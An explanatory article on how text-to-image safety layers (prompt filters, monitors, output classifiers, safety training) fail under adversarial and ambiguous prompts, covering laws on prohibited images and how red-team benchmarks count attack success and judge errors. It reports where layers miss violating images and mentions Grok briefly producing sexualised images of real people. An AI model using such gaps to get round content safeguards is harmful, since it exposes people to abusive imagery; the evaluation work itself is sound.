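# How text-to-image safety measures fail under adversarial and ambiguous prompts

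## How does an image generator decide what not to draw?

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream. Their developers prohibit certain pictures, such as sexual images of children, and enforce the prohibitions with a safety stack, which is all the checks inside and around a generator that are meant to stop prohibited images from reaching the user. The generator itself does very little of this checking, because it turns text into pictures by arithmetic, and no step of that arithmetic looks up whether a subject is allowed. Training can make a prohibited picture less likely, but separate models do most of the remaining work by checking the request before the generator runs and the picture afterwards.

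### From words to a picture

Software first cuts a prompt such as "a red kite over a beach" into tokens, the units of text that a language model handles. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word breaks into several. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and a neural network called a text encoder converts these numbers into embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents the meaning of a piece of text. The individual numbers have no obvious interpretation, but training places texts that people use in similar ways close together, so the position of one list relative to another reflects how similar their meanings are. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "A puppy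 asleep on a sofa" and "a young dog napping on a couch" share only the words "a" and "on", but a good encoder gives them similar embeddings. Context also affects the embedding, so "kite" gets different numbers next to "string" than next to "nest".

In most diffusion models, the most common design of the past few years, these embeddings are the generator's only information about the request. During training, the developer mixes random noise ε into a captioned picture x to get a noisy picture, roughly a·x + b·ε, where a and b set the proportions. The network estimates the noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption's embeddings. Over a very large number of examples, it learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats. The sample run in *FLUX.2 dev*,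 the model card for a widely available generator from Black Forest Labs, takes 50 steps, with 28 as a reasonable compromise. Broad layout tends to emerge in the early steps and detail in the later ones. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

The prompt steers each step through a technique called guidance. In its classic form, the network makes two estimates of the noise, N(p) with the prompt and N(0) without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

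guided estimate = N(0) + w × (N(p) − N(0))

The weight w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety somewhat. Some newer models are trained to imitate the guided result in a single pass. The formula works the same way for a beach and for a prohibited scene, but a family of defences called safety guidance adds a term that pushes the picture away from unwanted content. Because every run starts from fresh noise, the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture on one attempt and an unacceptable one on the next.

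Generators built into chat models can work differently. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company contrasts its older DALL·E generators, which use diffusion, with an autoregressive generator embedded in the chat model itself. An autoregressive model produces a picture as a sequence of pieces and predicts each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Everything the chat model has learned from text can then bear on the picture. That should help it to follow complicated instructions, and it also gives the developer a new place to intervene: the newsletter Interconnects argues that native generation lets a company align its images together with the rest of the model's behaviour. OpenAI has not stated the architecture of its 2026 generators in the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. (A system card is the document in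 which a developer describes a model's safeguards and safety tests.)

### Where the safeguards sit

Before training a generator, developers filter the training data so that the network has fewer prohibited pictures to learn from. Black Forest Labs (2026), a German developer, works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child sexual abuse material online, to remove known examples of such material. OpenAI runs classifiers over its training data for a similar purpose. Filtering is limited because generators can combine what they have learned. A network trained on photographs of a politician's face and of prison cells can put the politician in a cell, even if the training data never included such a picture.

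Further training can then make the generator less likely to draw prohibited content, even when the prompt asks for it. This is safety alignment in the narrow sense, which applies to the generator itself and not to the filters around it. Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its models in several rounds (extra training on a small, chosen set of examples) to suppress certain concepts. It aims to prevent users from making sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent, from either a prompt or an uploaded photograph. Another method of this kind, concept erasure, changes a model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen kind of content.

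A prompt filter checks the request before any image is made. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier that scores the text's embedding, or a language model that applies a written policy. Stopping a request here saves the computation needed to generate the image, but the filter has to predict from the words alone what the generator would draw. An output classifier inspects the finished image instead, so it can withhold the image however the prompt was worded. But it may be unable to identify a forged receipt, because the pixels may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a genuine one.

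### The stack around ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes a typical safety arrangement for a large hosted service. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a successor, Images 2.6, so this section uses the 2.5 stack as an example, not as the newest system.

A language model first compares a request for a picture with OpenAI's policy and blocks it if it violates the policy, a step OpenAI calls upstream refusal. Requests that pass go to the image system, where a second model, the monitor, checks both text and images. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. Before generation, the monitor checks everything the user has supplied, including uploaded pictures, and can stop the run (input blocking). The system also analyses instructions and photographs together, because two harmless inputs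 may combine to describe a harmful edit. After generation, the monitor checks the finished picture and can withhold it (output blocking).

Earlier versions arranged their safeguards in the same way but used different components. In the GPT-4o generator of March 2025, the chat model was also the first safeguard, because it could decline to call the image tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes safety classifiers doing the upstream checks that the September version gives to a language model. Its description of the monitor's training mentions content policies but not the intent of prompts. Both changes since April move the stack from matching categories towards interpreting requests. However, the same monitor still checks both the input and the output, so a misjudgement at one stage may recur at the other.

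OpenAI measured each layer separately for Images 2.0, so it is clearer how much each one contributes. It ran prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, had an automated grader judge each picture ten times, and used the consensus to identify violations. It then counted how many of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools to produce the picture.

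| Images 2.0, adversarial test | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
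| Violating images missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, both layers would have caught 469 of the 685 violating images. Only the image layer would have caught another 129, and only the prompt layer another 60, so neither is redundant. The remaining 27 escaped both layers, compared with about 20 expected if misses at each layer were independent. Their errors are therefore not wholly independent, though the gap is small. Some excess is what one would expect if some requests are hard for every kind of check.

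OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures, and credits that safety training for the fall in violating images from 22.0% in standard mode to 6.7% in thinking mode. But the safety layers caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained, so the end results were almost equal. Of all generated images, 0.9% would have been violations that passed every layer in standard mode, compared with 0.8% in thinking mode. A plausible reason is that the safety training removed the blatant cases, which the filters would have caught anyway, and left the subtle ones. Safeguards that fail on similar requests protect less in combination than their separate success rates would suggest. The figures also come from OpenAI's own prompts and grader, and the company cautions that such prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

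### Refusals, blocks and harmless pictures

A request for a prohibited picture can end safely in several ways. In a refusal, a language model declines the request before the image generator starts, and the user may get a written explanation. In a block, software around the generator either stops the request at the input or discards the finished picture. The generator can also produce a harmless picture by drawing a permitted version of the scene or leaving out the prohibited element.

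In OpenAI's main test of Images 2.5, most of the safe results were harmless images. For Sunburst, one of the release's two models, 77.0% of adversarial prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a prohibited image that would have reached the user. OpenAI does not separately report upstream refusals, or how many blocks involved the monitor withholding an image that had already been generated.

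A published safe rate is the share of test prompts that end in a refusal, a block or a harmless image, but these outcomes differ in what they show about a system's robustness. A refusal or an input block means that the generator never ran, so it gives no evidence of what the generator would have drawn. An output block means that the generator drew the prohibited picture and a single classifier kept it from the user. A harmless picture may result from safety alignment, lucky starting noise or the generator's inability to follow the prompt.

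### Hosted services and open weights

OpenAI can enforce every layer because the generator runs on its own machines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* documentation, developers who build on the 2.5 models can call the generator directly or have a chat model call it as a tool. Either way, OpenAI receives the prompt and returns the picture, so it can check both. It can also review use afterward. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

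Safety filters are harder to enforce on open-weight models. A neural network's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Black Forest Labs (2025) released the 32 billion weights of its image generator FLUX.2 [dev] on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with code to run it locally and a version optimised for consumer graphics cards. The licence prohibits unlawful use and requires filters whenever the model runs, and the company supplies them. But a prompt filter or output classifier is a separate program from the model. Users of a hosted service have no access to that program, while people running the model on their own computers decide whether to start it, so the licence's filter requirement is legally binding but not technically enforced. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, for a smaller model in the same family, NVIDIA tells users to set up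 their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls.

Data filtering and safety alignment are the only safeguards that remain in a model when its weights are released, and anyone who has the weights can undo them with further training. Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to spend more effort on limiting what the generator can draw. A hosted service can tolerate a generator that draws prohibited pictures fairly often, as the standard mode of Images 2.0 did in testing, as long as the service's monitor catches them.

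### Adversarial and ambiguous prompts

Adversarial and ambiguous prompts put particular strain on these layers. An adversarial prompt is deliberately worded to obtain a prohibited image despite the safeguards. Suppose a seaside resort offers its guests an image generator and forbids pictures of toy kites. A guest who knows the rule and describes a toy kite indirectly, hoping the filter will pass it, has written an adversarial prompt.

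An ambiguous prompt has both a permitted and a prohibited reading, or asks for something whose harm depends on context that it does not state. "A red kite over a beach" could mean a toy or a bird of prey, so it is ambiguous at a resort whose image generator is allowed to draw only one of them. A request for a signed delivery receipt has a clear meaning, but the picture could be used as a prop for a play or as false proof that a parcel arrived, and the wording does not show which.

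The two differ in the writer's purpose, but the generator receives only text. A guest who wants the toy and a guest who wants the bird can type the same sentence. When a prompt leaves a detail open, the generator fills it in with whatever its training has made likely. OpenAI measured a harmless form of this in 2025 with prompts such as "a doctor", which specify neither sex nor race. Across its prompts for a picture of one person, the GPT-4o generator drew men 79% of the time and DALL·E 3 drew them 86% of the time. The generator fills in a missing detail the same way when that detail determines whether the picture is prohibited, and later checks must assess the result.

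Ma, Wang and colleagues tested two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and four other models for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (January 2026). They concluded that the image generators were slightly better aligned in regulated categories, the kinds of image that laws or formal rules restrict, but remained fragile when a prompt was adversarial or ambiguous. "Aligned" has to describe the whole system here, because both generators are hosted services and an outside tester cannot reliably tell a generator that would not draw a picture from a filter that withheld it.

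## Which images are prohibited, and by whom?

An image can be off limits because a law forbids it, because the company that runs the generator refuses to generate it, or because researchers listed it as harmful when they designed a test. Laws and company rules agree closely on sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. They differ much more on violence, politics and satire, where companies often refuse to generate images that are legal to make.

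### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the most detailed legal rule on what a generator may produce. The regulation amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the rule took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

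The ban on non-consensual intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a credible body in an absurd setting still counts. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies do not count, and neither do nudes of unidentifiable people. People may change the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture, but may not edit it to expose more of the body. The exemptions for unrealistic and unidentifiable figures apply only to this part of the ban. The European Union treats wholly synthetic child sexual abuse material as a grave threat too, and takes its definition from an older directive.

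The European Union's ban also leaves out realistic partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so it appears not to cover an ordinary bikini picture. That is a little odd, because such a picture helped to bring about the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of reporting by Politico, traces the ban to an outcry over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

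Most of the duties fall on providers, roughly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the banned material. It also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classifiers and output controls. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

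This makes resistance to adversarial prompts a legal matter, at least for these two kinds of image. A single successful trick does not prove a breach, because the result has to be reproducible and the safeguards inadequate. A developer would find it harder to defend its safeguards if a well-known trick kept working for months. For open-weight models, the question is how much retraining counts as "significant technical modification", and the corrections expected under the law depend partly on how the developer released the model.

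Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, break the ban only if they use it in order to make the banned material, so accidental generation is not a breach. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private person who makes a fake nude of a neighbour is mainly a matter for national criminal law. Researchers can test a generator's safeguards against child sexual abuse material only where national law gives them a defence.

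National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News, found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of enforcement. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator.

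### The United States, Britain and China

The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. This includes computer-generated forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine picture. For images of adults, prosecutors must also prove other conditions, such as harm or intent to cause it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Act does not impose a duty on a developer merely because its model generated the image.

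In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create or request a photorealistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody else sees it. Sharing one was already a crime. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal content, including such images. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to criminalise making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce sexual images of children.

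China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover a much broader range of subjects. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that only develop a model or use it internally. The forbidden content includes incitement to subvert state power, harm to the country's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, violence and harmful false information. The prohibition applies to users as well as providers. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

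### What the companies refuse

OpenAI, Google and xAI can each refuse to generate a lawful image, and do so for different reasons and to different degrees. OpenAI sorts its image safety tests into sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and "other". The "other" category includes religious satire, which is lawful in most democracies.

OpenAI and Google have similar rules on nudity. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide for its models' behavior, ruled out erotica in its 2025 editions except in contexts where sensitive content is appropriate, such as science or art. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions. xAI is more permissive. Musk said in January 2026 that Grok's adult setting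 should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, comparable to an R-rated film.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are unusually explicit about violence, prohibiting gratuitous gore whether it is real or fictional. OpenAI's Model Spec restricts extreme gore, again with exceptions for art and history. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy focuses on illegal acts and harm to people, and contains little about fictional violence.

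All three companies prohibit sexual images of real people made without consent, but they handle other likenesses differently. When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o generator in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let them opt out. OpenAI still forbids deceptive uses of a likeness and now says that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes (convincing fabricated pictures) of real people, places or events violate its usage policies. Google forbids impersonation intended to deceive. After the Grok outcry, X announced that it would stop the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, which goes further than the European ban.

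OpenAI and Google restrict political content differently. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning as well as election interference, so even an honest campaign poster can violate them. Google's policy targets misleading claims about government and democratic processes. xAI has published less detail on the subject.

A written policy is only a rough guide to what a generator will refuse, because filters have to apply it to individual requests. OpenAI reports that it has shifted its evaluations from matching images against a taxonomy towards assessing the risk that they cause real harm. Two images under the same policy heading can therefore get different results.

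### What researchers put on their lists

Researchers need a fixed list of prohibited content before they can write test prompts, and each list reflects its authors' purpose. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced with an early safety method for diffusion models, covers images people may find offensive or upsetting. Its roughly 4,700 prompts come from Lexica, a site where users searched prompts and the resulting images.

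In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead drew their categories from the usage policies of DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Microsoft, Meta and Google. They defined six main categories and fourteen subcategories, which they justify on three grounds: some content offends users, political content provokes public controversy, and copyright infringement, the only group based mainly on law, exposes companies to legal liability.

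Ma and colleagues based the compliance test in their January 2026 safety report on China's Interim Measures. The test has seven main categories, 23 subcategories and 74 specific scenarios. The table shows where each subject falls in the three lists.

| Subject | I2P | Zhang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues, compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sexual content | Pornography: explicit, borderline | Violent and sexually explicit content |
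| Violence | Violence | Violence: weapons and conflicts, bloody content | Violent and sexually explicit content |
| Shock | Shocking images | Disturbing content: terrifying, other | No separate category |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | No separate category | Within violent content |
| Hate and harassment | Hate; harassment | No separate category | Hate speech and discrimination; harassment within personal rights |
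| Crime | Illegal activity | Drugs, illegal trade, theft, other | Terrorism and extremism; fraud within misinformation |
| Politics | None | Political figures, political metaphor | Political subversion and national security |
| Copyright and trademarks | None | Logos, cartoon characters | Intellectual property infringement |
| False information | None | None | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Likeness and privacy | None | None | Personal rights and privacy |

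None of the fourteen finer categories in T2I-RiskyPrompt is named for child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent, the two kinds of image the EU bans outright. The "explicit pornography" category concerns how much a picture shows, while the EU rule on intimate images depends on who is in it and whether that person agreed. A generator could therefore do badly on the pornography prompts and still comply with European law if it drew only invented adults. It could also do well on those prompts and still break the law.

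### What "regulated" means in the January 2026 report

Ma and colleagues refer in their conclusion to "regulated visual risk categories". The phrase most naturally refers to their compliance test, the only one of their three image tests built from a legal text. "Regulated" then means regulated in China, as the researchers translated the rules into categories. The scenarios under political subversion include propaganda that rejects the socialist system, false depictions of national territory and damage to national symbols. Many such images would be lawful political speech in Europe or the United States.

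The categories also differ from the law. Terrorism has its own main category but also appears under national security and violent content. One copyright scenario covers the unauthorised use of audio, which a still image cannot contain. To judge an image, Ma and colleagues gave a vision-language model the name and definition of a category and told it to decide on visual evidence alone. An image "violates regulation" in this test if it visibly fits the researchers' definition. No court or regulator has agreed that it breaks the Interim Measures, and the team warns against reading its results as regulatory judgments. The prompts are private for now, so outsiders cannot check how closely they follow the law.

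The law also applies differently to the two generators. ByteDance must follow the Interim Measures when it offers Seedream to the Chinese public. Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China, so a Nano Banana Pro image that fails a political category does not necessarily break any rule that applies to Google.

Ma and colleagues use "regulated" even more loosely in the other two tests, and it doesn't mean "illegal" in any of the three. They chose nudity, violence and gore, and hate for their adversarial test because providers of image generators strictly restrict them, which is a matter of company policy. For their standard benchmark, they suggest that clearer copyright and identity constraints explain the better results for intellectual property and public figures.

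### Violence: usually lawful, often refused

An image of a bloody medieval battle is lawful in most places, whether painted or computer-generated. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors and held that depictions of violence are protected speech. The European ban covers sexual material, not ordinary gore. However, Germany criminalises distributing some depictions that glorify cruelty, and China's Interim Measures list violence among forbidden content.

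Even so, the battle scene could fail almost any policy or test. Google's app guidelines would prohibit it if the gore was gratuitous. Zhang and colleagues would classify it as bloody content, and Ma and colleagues have a compliance scenario for graphic violence and cruelty. A company may have good reasons to refuse it, such as a young audience or its advertisers' comfort, but generating it is not necessarily illegal.

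Regulation can also apply to a picture that nobody prohibits. Jarovsky notes that EU law requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format, and that the grace period for systems on the market before August ended on 2 December 2026. This duty applies to a picture of a kite over a beach as much as to one of a battle.

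## How is a safety failure counted?

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image, under a stated rule for counting attempts and judging images. The rule can affect the rate as much as the system does. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier papers that report success rates of 31% and 86% against the same generator, OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Those papers used different categories, judges and denominators, so differences between the attacks may explain little of the gap.

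### What the tester has to fix first

A safety test needs prompts that actually ask for prohibited images. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the prompts in I2P, which many studies use. The annotators found that 36.3% of the prompts were harmless or irrelevant and another 35.1% concerned copyright, which I2P's original labels do not cover. Chatbot tests have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten "harmful" political prompts from one well-known study and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

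The tester also has to specify the whole system, not just the generator. Zhang and colleagues tested one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with several filters. Of the undisguised prompts, 2% produced a risky image with a keyword filter and 67% did with a classifier called NSFW-I. A hosted service can change its filters without changing its name, so a result for one also needs a date.

Finally, the tester has to decide how to count a forbidden request that produces a harmless picture. Suppose a guest at the seaside resort asks for a forbidden toy kite and gets an empty beach. OpenAI would count this as safe, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what reaches users. A researcher who counts every request that gets past the filters would record a successful attack.

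Harmless pictures can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) note that a broken generator that produces only noise can pass a yes-or-no safety check. They therefore sort images into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant to the prompt. Under this scheme, a defence that turns every request into noise would score badly.

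### One image, or at least one in several

The simplest rate uses one image per prompt. If 1,000 prompts yield 50 prohibited images, the attack success rate is 5%. Other testers generate k images for each prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one image is prohibited. If every image has the same chance p of being prohibited, and the tries are independent, the two rates are related by:

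chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI reported a 1.09% failure rate for Sunburst in its adversarial test of Images 2.5. If each attempt independently had that chance of causing a failure, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 67% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.9891^100). This estimate applies only to attempts as difficult as OpenAI's test prompts.

The formula can also convert a rate over several images back to a rate per image. Suppose a tester makes three images per prompt, as Kharlapenko and colleagues do, and 20.7% of prompts succeed at least once. If the tries are again independent and have equal chances of success, the rate per image is 1 − 0.793^(1/3), or about 7.4%. Comparing the 20.7% directly with another system's one-image rate would make the first system's failure rate look almost three times as high as it is.

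Real prompts differ in their chance of success, which affects how much repeated tries raise the success rate. Suppose 100 prompts have an overall one-image success rate of 20%. If each prompt has a 20% chance, ten tries at each will raise the rate to about 89%. If 20 prompts always succeed and 80 never do, the rate will stay at 20%. The 67% in the OpenAI example therefore applies best to 100 different prompts drawn from the same pool. For a randomly chosen prompt repeated 100 times, the chance could be as low as 1.09%. In the second example, 7.4% is the lowest possible average if tries are independent but prompts differ. The average would approach 20.7% if the successful prompts succeeded nearly every time.

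Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot ignored how many tries each attack had. The supposedly better attack had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the other, but it had 392 tries per request while the other had one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

Some image studies generate only one image per prompt. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) does this with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Fixing the seed makes the result easier to reproduce, but testing only one seed cannot show how often another would have changed the outcome.

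### Fixed prompts and adaptive testing

A fixed test gives every system the same prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect. OpenAI ran one set of prompts through Images 2.0 and 2.5 and compared the results with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. The failure rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst, but the difference was not statistically significant.

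Fixed tests become less informative as developers learn what is in them. A developer can block the known prompts without correcting the weakness behind them, and Kharlapenko and colleagues report that successful human-written prompts often stop working for this reason. Prompts also transfer poorly between systems. The team retested prompts that an earlier project had developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on the newer GPT-Image-2. That failure to transfer is only weak evidence that GPT-Image-2 would resist prompts written for it.

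In an adaptive test, the tester changes the prompts based on how the system responds. This is closer to how a determined user behaves, but the result depends on the tester's skill and budget as well as the system's safeguards. A useful report therefore includes the number of requests the tester made and the feedback the system gave. It also specifies whether the success rate counts the failed prompts from the search or only the prompts chosen at the end.

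Fixed and adaptive tests can rank the same systems differently. Suppose the resort is choosing between two image generators. The first blocks every phrase on a public list of toy-kite prompts, so it fails on only 1% of a fixed test based on that list. The second was built without the list and fails on 5%, but it has a good output classifier. After a day of adaptive testing, the tester might succeed with 30% of prompts on the first system and 8% on the second. In this invented example, both rankings would be correct, because the first system is better against known prompts but worse against a persistent guest. Ma and colleagues' January 2026 report is useful here because it includes both benchmark and adversarial evaluations.

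### JailbreakDiffBench

Jin and colleagues created JailbreakDiffBench (ICCV 2025) to give researchers a common protocol. It includes 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful prompts from seven sources, 2,000 adversarial prompts, and about 11,400 labelled images from ten generators. Five people labelled each item, and a label needed at least three votes. They discussed any item where no label had a majority.

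The benchmark first tests prompt filters and output classifiers separately. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Check | What it inspects | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Multihead Detector | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
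| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o was the best of the output classifiers but a poor prompt filter, because it flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool may have scored very low partly because OpenAI and JailbreakDiffBench define unsafe content differently. JailbreakDiffBench treats references to famous people as potentially unsafe, for example, but a tool built for another policy need not flag them.

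The second part of the benchmark tests complete systems. Jin and colleagues took 400 harmful prompts, 50 from each of eight categories, and left out copyright because annotators could not reliably check it. They applied five existing attack methods and reported results for seven generators. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, Multihead Detector checked the images, and GPT-4o judged whether the images that got through were harmful.

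Three main rates measure safety failures. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass both filters. The attack success rate counts only those that also produce an image an automated judge considers harmful, and the human-verified rate requires people to agree with the judge. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 228 of 400 prompts (57%) passed both filters. Only 33 of them produced an image that GPT-4o judged harmful, and people confirmed 32. Most of the prompts that passed the filters had apparently lost the prohibited content.

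The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between attacks. On the generator FLUX.1-dev, one attack had a bypass rate of 54% and a success rate of 4.75%, while another had 8.25% for both. The first had more than six times the bypass rate, but the second produced more harmful images. The formal definition of success in *JailbreakDiffBench* also requires the image to match the original request, but the formula in the paper's supplement omits this condition.

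The results are weaker evidence of which generator is safest. Jin and colleagues suggest that older generators tend to be more vulnerable, but the success rate of the most successful attack on each generator ranged only from 6.75% to 8.25%, a difference of six prompts out of 400. All seven generators were behind the same two filters, which probably made their results much more similar. The test also did not include closed commercial services.

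### When the judge is wrong

Large tests need an automatic judge, and its mistakes change the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect as:

measured rate = (share of violations caught × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs flagged × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on 50% of attempts and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of violations and flags 16% of harmless outputs on the first system, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and the researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

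False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 1% and the judge had GPT-4o's error rates from JailbreakDiffBench, the measured rate would be about 3.7%, and more than three quarters of the reported failures would be false alarms. A very low measured rate means there were few false alarms, but the judge could still have missed many violations. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors, but gives no error rates for the Images 2.5 test. If its grader detected only half of the unsafe images that got through, and raised no false alarms, the true failure rate would be 2.18% rather than the measured 1.09%.

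Researchers can also get different numbers from the same judge. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. *AEGIS* (2026) uses 0.5, *SHIFT* (2026) uses 0.6 and *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses 0.7. The nudity measure in *AEGIS* also includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of a sunbather could count as a successful attack. *SHIFT* reports the number of detections, so one picture can count several times. Changing the judge can have a larger effect, because detectors miss different things. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the classifier Q16 flagged 12.5% of the images from one group of prompts as unsafe, while Stable Diffusion's own filter flagged 1.5%.

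Using the same classifier in the defence and as the judge creates a further problem, because the defence may pass the classifier's check without removing the prohibited content. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses NudeNet for both, so it repeats the evaluation with an unrelated classifier. The scores change somewhat, but the method keeps its advantage.

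Researchers usually check these counts against human ratings. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images and used the labels to test the judges from earlier studies. On nudity from DALL·E 3, NudeNet found only 8% of the violations that people identified. Another judge, InternVL2, found 79%, but about two thirds of the images it flagged were not violations. The team then rescored earlier attacks with a judge calibrated against the human labels. In one case, the number of successful prompts fell from 55 to 5 out of 75.

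Researchers can also use such labels to correct a measured rate. For nonsexual violations on DALL·E 3, 49% of the images flagged by the calibrated judge were real violations, and the judge found 69% of all violations. If it flagged 10% of a similar collection of images, the true share would be about 10% × 0.49 ÷ 0.69, or 7.1%. Checking only the flagged images, as Jin and colleagues did for their human-verified rate, removes false alarms but does not find the violations the judge missed. If GPT-4o missed harmful images as often in their attack test as in their classifier test, the 32 confirmed successes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would imply about 37 in total.

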